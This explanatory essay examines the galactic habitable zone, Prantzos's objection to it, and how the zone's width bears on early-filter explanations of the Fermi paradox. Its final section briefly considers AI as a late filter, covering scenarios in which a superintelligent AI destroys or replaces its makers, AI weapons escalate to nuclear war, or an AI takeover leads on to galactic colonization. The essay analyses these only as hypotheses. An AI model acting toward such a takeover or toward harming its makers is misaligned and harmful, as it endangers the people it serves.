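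The risk from bursts is much higher if damage to the ozone layer is enough. Barnes and colleagues cite a model in which a burst at 2,000 parsecs destroys about a third of the ozone for several years and increases damage to DNA 16-fold. They also cite Piran and Jimenez (2014), who calculated a 50 percent chance that a burst had removed Earth's ozone and caused an extinction within the past 500 million years. If bursts occur at random, that is about 1.4 per billion years, close to the rate that Gehrels and colleagues found for supernovae within 8 parsecs. If both are right, Prantzos's map misses about half of the ozone-destroying explosions near the Sun because it leaves out bursts. But his reply about supernovae applies here too, because losing the ozone for a few years does not sterilize a planet.

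Bursts also threaten different parts of the Galaxy than supernovae do. The most luminous kind is much less common where metallicity exceeds about a third of the Sun's, and Gonzalez infers that the Galaxy's outskirts have gradually become more dangerous relative to the inner region. Supernovae are a greater danger to the inner region because they are most frequent where most stars form. A map that includes only supernovae may therefore understate the danger in the outer disk.

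### Later maps

Several groups have mapped the zone since Prantzos, including Gowanlock and colleagues, who had defended such mapping against his doubts. *Evaluating Galactic Habitability*, published in 2017 by a group led by Duncan Forgan, set survival to zero where the supernova rate is twice the rate near the Sun. The table compares four of these maps.

| Map | Method | Main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
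| Gowanlock and colleagues, 2011 | Model of individual stars | Long recovery after supernovae | Most suitable planets in the inner Galaxy |
| Forgan and colleagues, 2017 | Simulation of the Milky Way and its neighbors | Migrating giant planets; no survival above twice the Sun's supernova rate | Broad zone from the center to about 10 kpc |
| Spitoni and colleagues, 2025 | Model of gas and stars in rings 2 kpc wide | Constant chance of forming an Earth above a tenth of solar metallicity; no survival above one or two times the Sun's supernova rate | Peak at 10 kpc with the stricter limit, 8 kpc with the looser one |
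| Barnes and colleagues, 2026 | Simulation of many galaxies | Lineweaver's metallicity curve; only total extinctions count | Broad peak from 1 to 10 kpc |

Some of these results measure different quantities. Spitoni and colleagues count suitable stars in each ring, which moves their peak outward because rings farther out cover more area. Barnes and colleagues measure the habitable time produced per unit of mass, averaged over galaxies with a wide range of masses, so their result is not strictly a map of the Milky Way.

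None of the four maps supports a ring only 2 kpc wide. Even in the map that peaks at the Sun's distance, the ring at 12 kpc has more than a third as many suitable stars as the ring at 8 kpc. Gowanlock and colleagues were right that the zone can be mapped, but the groups that have tried still disagree about the inner disk. In the stricter version of Spitoni's model, no star at 4 kpc is suitable, while in the map of Barnes and colleagues, 4 kpc is well inside the peak.

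That difference comes from how the models treat supernovae, not planets. For planets, Spitoni and colleagues use Prantzos's constant chance of 0.4, while Barnes and colleagues keep Lineweaver's curve, which gives lower odds in the metal-rich inner disk. The inner disk does badly in Spitoni's model because the model permanently excludes any star that formed while the local supernova rate was above the limit, even if the rate later fell. Barnes and colleagues treat nearly all supernovae as harmless. The decline beyond 10 kpc in their map comes from a lack of metals, so it depends on Lineweaver's curve, which the Kepler results have largely superseded.

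Spitoni and colleagues also tested the effect of the time needed for evolution, which Prantzos had left out. Allowing 3 billion years for oxygen to build up reduces the number of suitable Sun-like stars in the ring at 8 kpc from 1.12 billion to 0.95 billion, a drop of about 15 percent. Leaving out this delay changes the count little because most stars there are old enough.

Their main subject was stellar migration, which earlier maps had ignored. Stars can move several kiloparsecs from where they formed. In the version with moderate migration, 44 percent of the suitable Sun-like stars now near the Sun's distance from the galactic center formed there, and about 42 percent came from the rings at 4 and 6 kpc. The Sun may have migrated too. Gonzalez cites an estimate that it formed about 5 kpc from the center, which would put its birthplace outside the ring proposed in 2004.

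In an extreme case, about 6 billion years after the Galaxy began to form, migration raises the number of suitable stars at 18 kpc almost fivefold compared with the same model without it. At 12 kpc today, the increase is 18 percent with moderate migration and 38 percent in the extreme case. The model bases a star's supernova risk on its final location, even for the time before it arrived there, so it probably understates the risk to stars that migrated from the inner disk. Even a fivefold increase at 18 kpc adds few stars, since only about 1 percent of the disk's stars lie beyond 17 kpc. Migration matters more as a problem for any sharp boundary, because a migrating star keeps the metals it formed with but faces the hazards of the region it moves to.

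Gonzalez still defends the zone, and his 2025 paper explains its two edges much as he did in 2001. But he concedes that the locations of the boundaries "are not yet well known", which is close to what Prantzos argued in 2008. He adds that about 76 percent of the Galaxy's stellar mass lies closer to the center than the Sun does, and takes this as a hint that the inner Galaxy is less habitable. This is weak evidence, because a randomly chosen star would be at least as far out as the Sun about a quarter of the time. The condition that once made the zone very thin, an orbit near the corotation circle, is no better established than before. Recent estimates Gonzalez cites put the circle anywhere from the Sun's distance to about 16 kpc from the center.

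### How far one number moves the peak

Tsumura (2026), in *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks*, shows how much of the disagreement could come from supernovae alone. The model multiplies the density of stars by factors for metals, age and supernova survival. Metals and age change slowly with distance, so the number of civilizations per area at distance r is roughly proportional to:

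e^(−r/h) × exp[−k e^(−(r − R)/h)]

Here h is 2.6 kpc, the distance over which stellar density falls by a factor of e, and R is the Sun's distance of 8.2 kpc. The number k sets the strength of supernova damage, and a planet at the Sun's distance survives with probability e^(−k). The first term falls with distance and the second rises. They balance at:

r = R + h ln k

When k is 0.05, 95 percent of planets at the Sun's distance from the Galaxy's center survive, and the peak is 0.4 kpc from the center. When 50 percent survive, the peak moves out to 7.2 kpc, and when k is 5, it reaches 12 kpc. Varying k alone reproduces the whole range of published peaks, from the Galaxy's center to the outer disk.

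The values are not equally plausible. A peak at 12 kpc requires supernovae to rule out more than 99 percent of planets at the Sun's distance. Even the 50 percent case assumes that supernovae do more harm than Lineweaver and colleagues estimated, since they put survival at one half only where supernovae are twice as frequent as near the Sun. If Prantzos is right that complex life usually recovers, k is small and most suitable planets are in the inner Galaxy. But no measurement has yet determined k, so Prantzos's claim that the zone's limits are undetermined still holds for the inner disk.

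Tsumura also asks how the zone's position affects a civilization's chance of contact. Two civilizations can make contact if a signal can travel between them within a civilization's communicating lifetime. For a civilization at the Sun's distance, the chance of having no other civilization in range is 36 percent when the peak is at 2.2 kpc, 39 percent at 7.2 kpc and 19 percent at 12 kpc. Tsumura concludes that moving the zone has only a modest effect on local contact.

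Part of that result comes from how the model is set up. Tsumura fixes the share of stars with civilizations at the Sun's distance and lets the total for the Galaxy vary, from 34 civilizations with the middle peak to 382 with the outer one. This is sensible for studying humanity's own failure to detect anyone, which mainly constrains the density nearby, but it means the local density can't change when the zone moves. If the total were instead held at 91, as in Tsumura's model without a habitable zone, the local density would be 11 times as high with the middle peak as with the outer one. The chance of having no partner in range would then be about 8 percent with the middle peak and 67 percent with the outer one.

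## What the objection does to early-filter explanations of the Fermi paradox

Prantzos's 2008 paper does not discuss the Fermi paradox or the Great Filter, but it bears on both through an argument by Hanson and Bostrom. A star system produces a visible civilization only if it passes every step of the filter, so its overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. We see no other civilizations, so this product must be very small. If one step is easier than it looked, the others must together be harder by the same factor, and some of them may lie ahead of us.

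This is why Bostrom hoped that Mars would prove lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, and the filter would more likely be in our future. A wide habitable zone is similarly bad news, because a star's location then explains less of the silence. Other steps would have to be harder to explain the rest, but those could still be early ones. The filter could also be smaller than it seems. Hanson allowed, for example, that fast interstellar travel might be effectively impossible. How bad the news is depends on how much of the filter the zone accounted for and which other steps are likely to make up the difference.

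### The zone's share of the filter

*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos 2013) estimates how many stars the filter applies to. The Galaxy has formed about 10 stars a year for 10 billion years, or 100 billion in all. About 10 percent of them have between 0.7 and 1.1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars burn out too soon, and a planet warm enough for liquid water around a lighter star would orbit so close that one side might always face the star. Surveys had found planets of 3 to 30 Earth masses around 13 percent of stars, which Prantzos used as an optimistic estimate of the share with a habitable planet. That gives about 0.1 new habitable planets a year, and at most about a billion suitable stars in the Galaxy today.

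For the expected number of visible civilizations in the Galaxy to be less than one, a suitable star's chance of producing one must be below one in a billion, which is nine factors of ten. Lineweaver's ring, with about a tenth of the Galaxy's stars, accounts for one of them. The strictest version of the zone, in which Gonzalez also required an orbit near the corotation circle, would account for about two. The zone's share is even smaller if we also have to explain why we detect no civilizations in other galaxies. Hanson suggested that eleven steps, each with a chance of about 1 percent, would account for an empty observable universe. Those steps amount to 22 factors of ten, and having the right planet around the right star was just one of the eleven.

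A factor of ten can still matter if the Galaxy is close to the borderline between having some civilizations and having none. If civilizations arise independently and the expected number is n, the chance that there are none is e^(−n). The table shows how this chance changes when a narrow zone reduces n tenfold.

| Expected number of visible civilizations, wide zone | Chance of none, wide zone | Chance of none, narrow zone |
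|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The narrow zone makes a large difference only if the expected number of civilizations would otherwise be between about 1 and 30. Above that range the silence remains a puzzle even with a narrow zone, and below it there was little to explain. Since estimates of the number differ by many powers of ten, it would be a coincidence if the true value fell in this range.

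Lineweaver's zone also makes the paradox harder to explain in one respect, because about three quarters of its stars are older than the Sun. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (Vukotić and Ćirković 2007) made the same point about Lineweaver's earlier estimate that the median Earth-like planet is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. Most estimates put the time needed to colonize the Galaxy below 100 million years. A narrow zone therefore removes nine tenths of the candidates but leaves about 100 million suitable stars, most of them old enough for a civilization to have reached us long ago. Prantzos's wider zone doesn't obviously ease this problem, because it includes more metal-poor stars, many of them old.

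### Prantzos's own treatment of the paradox

Prantzos later studied the Fermi paradox directly, using a shortened form of the Drake equation, the formula that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 for the number of civilizations in the Galaxy:

N = R_ASTRO × f_BIOTEC × L

N is the number of technological civilizations that exist at one time. R_ASTRO is the rate at which habitable planets form, f_BIOTEC is the share of them that produce a technological civilization, and L is the average lifetime of such a civilization. Prantzos set R_ASTRO at 0.1 per year and spread the civilizations uniformly over a disk 12 kpc in radius and 1 kpc thick. The calculation includes no habitable zone, which fits the 2008 conclusion, although Prantzos doesn't give that conclusion as the reason.

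In *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020), Prantzos worked out how much of the Galaxy these civilizations would occupy. Each one expands at an average speed v for as long as it lasts, and its colonies count as part of it. Once its territory is wider than the disk is thick, it can grow only outward within the disk. The fraction of the Galaxy that all the civilizations cover is then:

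F = R_ASTRO × f_BIOTEC × L × (vL)² / (3 R_G²)

R_G is the radius of the disk. Coverage grows as L³, with one factor of L because longer-lived civilizations are more numerous and two because each covers a larger area. It grows as L⁴ while the territories are still small enough to expand in all directions. A tenfold cut in R_ASTRO is offset if civilizations last 2.2 times as long (10^(1/3)) under the L³ scaling, or 1.8 times as long under L⁴.

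Suppose that one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilization and that each civilization expands at a thousandth of the speed of light. To cover the Galaxy, civilizations would have to last about 3.6 million years, and about 360 would exist at once. With a tenth as many habitable planets, they would have to last 7.8 million years, and about 80 would exist at once. A narrow habitable zone therefore roughly doubles the required lifetime. This hardly changes the range of possibilities, because nobody knows how long civilizations last to within even a factor of a thousand. The result depends somewhat on steady expansion. If civilizations spread by a kind of random walk, an alternative Prantzos mentions, the same reduction in habitable planets would multiply the required lifetime by about 2.5 to 3.2.

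Treating the narrow zone as a tenfold cut overstates its effect. A ring that includes the Sun removes habitable planets elsewhere in the Galaxy but leaves just as many nearby, so it matters only for civilizations that would have come from outside the ring. Prantzos acknowledged that the results would change if some parts of the Galaxy were systematically favored.

Prantzos concluded that L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, is the most important factor for contact, and that much of its possible range gives only a "weak" paradox. In 2013 Prantzos called the paradox "strong" if more than 100 civilizations could together fill the Galaxy while expanding at no more than a hundredth of the speed of light. With fewer civilizations, it is easier to believe that all of them stayed home, gave up or chose not to disturb us. By 2020 Prantzos was unsure whether any reasonable values give a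 strong paradox. At speeds below a hundredth of the speed of light, civilizations would have to last more than about a million years to fill the Galaxy, roughly how long a mammal species survives on Earth.

Hanson and Bostrom would disagree about the weak cases, since they think a single expanding civilization is enough. Hanson argued that once a civilization has spread beyond the reach of any one disaster, only a similarly advanced rival should stop it, because other colonies would resettle any that failed. L would then be practically unlimited, and the lifespan of a mammal species would be a poor guide to it. Prantzos assumes instead that a civilization and all its colonies end after about the same time. If that is wrong, even a small number of civilizations should have filled the Galaxy.

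A short L is also a late filter, but Prantzos's emphasis on lifetime is not evidence for one. The calculation shows that contact is very sensitive to L, but not that L is more likely than f_BIOTEC to be small.

### Which early filters remain

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, asked which factor is most likely responsible for the silence, and argued that the paradox comes largely from multiplying single best guesses as if they were certain. In their simplest example, nine unknown factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for every factor gives each star a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization, or about 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, so an empty Galaxy looks impossible. If each factor can instead fall anywhere in its range, the Galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors may be much smaller than 0.1.

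They then estimated the uncertainty in each term of the Drake equation: about one order of magnitude for the star formation rate, about two for the number of habitable planets per system and about eight for the lifetime of civilizations. For the origin of life they used 200 orders of magnitude, because chemists don't know what reactions it required, how much suitable material a planet had or how often the reactions would succeed. With these uncertainties, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is 52 percent before taking into account that we have found no sign of other civilizations. Taking that into account raises it to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on whether the evidence is a limited search for signals or the absence of any settlement.

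A narrow zone adds little to this. If there are only a tenth as many habitable planets, the same distributions raise the 52 percent to about 58 percent, so abandoning the narrow zone lowers the figure by only about six points.

In their calculation, seeing no sign of other civilizations lowers the most uncertain estimates most. When they assume that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy, the median estimate for the origin of life falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median lifetime of civilizations hardly changes. Most of the factor of ten that the habitable zone no longer explains would therefore be attributed to the origin of life, which is behind us, and very little to our future.

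The figure of 200 is a shaky judgment, but the conclusion doesn't depend on a number that large. Sandberg and colleagues found that the conclusion would change if the uncertainty about past steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude, or if it turned out to be radically uncertain whether civilizations become detectable. The dispute over the zone is about one order of magnitude, so settling it would not be enough to change the conclusion.

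Some biologists and astronomers take the early appearance of life on Earth as a sign that life starts easily. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is It Just a Matter of Time?*, suggest for this reason that the origin of life may be an unlikely candidate for the filter. Hanson had already given a reason for caution. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, the three hardest of which would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. On the rare occasions when all five open in time, each of those three takes about a fifth to a quarter of an hour, however hard it is. We could only find ourselves on a planet where every step succeeded in time, so a step that happened quickly here may still be extremely improbable.

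According to Wilman and colleagues, the most commonly suggested early filter is the evolution of complex cells, the kind that make up all plants and animals. All such cells share a common ancestor, which suggests that they evolved only once. Bostrom added that they took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler cells. Some of that delay may have been due to a lack of oxygen, which began to accumulate about 2.4 billion years ago. Some biologists also question whether the transition was as unusual as it looks. Intelligence is another candidate, since extensive, human-like tool use has evolved only once on Earth. None of these steps depends on a planet's position in the disk, except that a slower step leaves more time for an explosion to interrupt it.

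The objection removes more of the Rare Earth hypothesis, but not most of it. Besides a good location in the Galaxy, the hypothesis's conditions include a suitable star, an orbit where water stays liquid, the right planetary mass, plate tectonics, a large moon and a helpful arrangement of other planets, such as a Jupiter to deflect comets. Sandberg and colleagues note that Rare Earth arguments can put the number of habitable planets per system below 10^−12. A location requirement that rules out nine stars in ten would account for only one of those twelve factors of ten.

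The reasoning behind Prantzos's objection threatens the Rare Earth hypothesis more than the loss of the galactic habitable zone does. Prantzos argued that nobody can say how much supernovae harm complex life in general when Earth is the only example. For the same reason, nobody can say how much complex life depends on a large moon or plate tectonics. Wilman and colleagues report that critics of Rare Earth make this point, and that astronomers now question whether Jupiter protects the inner planets at all. The conditions may also not be independent. If Earth could not have formed without Jupiter, for example, multiplying separate probabilities for the two would exaggerate how rare Earth is.

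### Explosions that reset evolution

Explosions could account for much more of the silence if they affected the whole Galaxy. Annis (1999), in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, proposed that gamma-ray bursts repeatedly wiped out land life everywhere in the Galaxy until recently. Astronomers saw about 300 bursts a year across roughly a billion galaxies, so Annis estimated an average of one burst per galaxy every 3 million years. Annis assumed that bursts became rarer as star formation declined, which would make the present interval about 220 million years, and estimated that land animals need about 200 million years to evolve intelligence. Intelligent life would therefore have been impossible for most of the Galaxy's history and would only now be appearing, perhaps in many places at once.

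This is a temporary early filter. It requires neither that life is rare nor that civilizations destroy themselves. Cirkovic (2004), in *Earths*, contrasted it with Rare Earth by calling Earths rare in time, not in space. It also removes the long head start that Lineweaver's older planets would have had, because the time since the last reset matters, not the planet's age.

Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, tested the idea in a simulation of a billion stars. Bursts became less frequent over time, and each burst had a probability Q of resetting evolution on any planet. Very few planets much older than Earth had produced intelligent life when Q was high, but many had when it was low. The proposal therefore depends on the value of Q, and Annis had assumed that every burst was lethal throughout the Galaxy.

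Prantzos's survival argument bears on this assumption. If sea life survives the loss of the ozone layer and animals can return to land, a burst delays intelligence but does not prevent it. Annis could accept this, because the model needs only repeated setbacks on land, and Prantzos's "few hundred million years" for recovery is close to Annis's own figure. But the model does require frequent resets on nearly every planet. With one reset every 3 million years, the earlier formula for quiet periods gives a planet about a 10^−29 chance of having had the 200 million undisturbed years it needs. If only one burst in a hundred affects a given planet, the chance is 51 percent.

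The rate of ozone-destroying bursts that Piran and Jimenez calculated for Earth, about 1.4 per billion years, is far too low to have prevented early civilizations. At that rate, 76 percent of planets at any moment would have gone the previous 200 million years without such a burst. Five billion years ago, the share would have been about 13 percent if the rate declined as Annis assumed, and nearly half with the slower decline that Ćirković and Vukotić used. With hundreds of millions of suitable planets, either share would have left many where an early civilization could have arisen. The proposal could still hold if bursts do much more lasting harm than destroying ozone for a few years, but nobody has shown that they do.

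Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledged that the harm from bursts is controversial and treated bursts as a stand-in for any Galaxy-wide catastrophe. They also made predictions that could count against the idea if they proved false, including that simple life is common and that nobody will find traces of civilizations much older than ours. For now, Prantzos's reasoning damages this early-filter explanation more than any other. If it fails, other steps must account for nearly all of the silence, not just one more factor of ten.

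If explosions don't effectively reset evolution, this would also help a different early-filter argument. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligent life took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear. If evolution and the lives of stars run on unrelated timescales, such a close match is unlikely unless intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, in which case only a few lucky planets ever produce it. Vukotić and Ćirković replied that the timescales are not independent if explosions reset evolution on many planets together, but this reply fails if the resets are ineffective.

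### AI as a late filter

Some proposed late filters involve artificial intelligence. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter*, suggested that civilizations typically develop superintelligent AI before they can settle other planets, and that they last less than 200 years as a result. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) describes one way this could happen, in which civilizations use AI in weapons and a conflict escalates to nuclear war.

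The usual objection is that an AI which replaced its makers could spread through space itself. Hanson thought self-copying machine intelligences able to travel between stars might be possible within a few centuries, and Bostrom thought AI-run probes were the most likely way to colonize the Galaxy. If so, an AI takeover would change who colonizes the Galaxy but would not explain why nobody has. To act as a filter, AI would have to destroy its makers and then perish or stay home. A nuclear war that destroyed both would be enough, but such wars would have to end almost every civilization. Even if 99 percent ended this way, that would account for only two of the nine factors of ten.

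The width of the habitable zone barely affects either side. With Prantzos's figure of 0.1 habitable planets a year, and civilizations that last 200 years, at most 20 would exist at once, typically about 18,000 light-years apart. A narrow zone would reduce that maximum to 2. In both cases, the civilizations would be gone long before a signal could cross the distance between them. If an AI outlived its makers and expanded, it would have had time to reach us whether the zone is wide or narrow.
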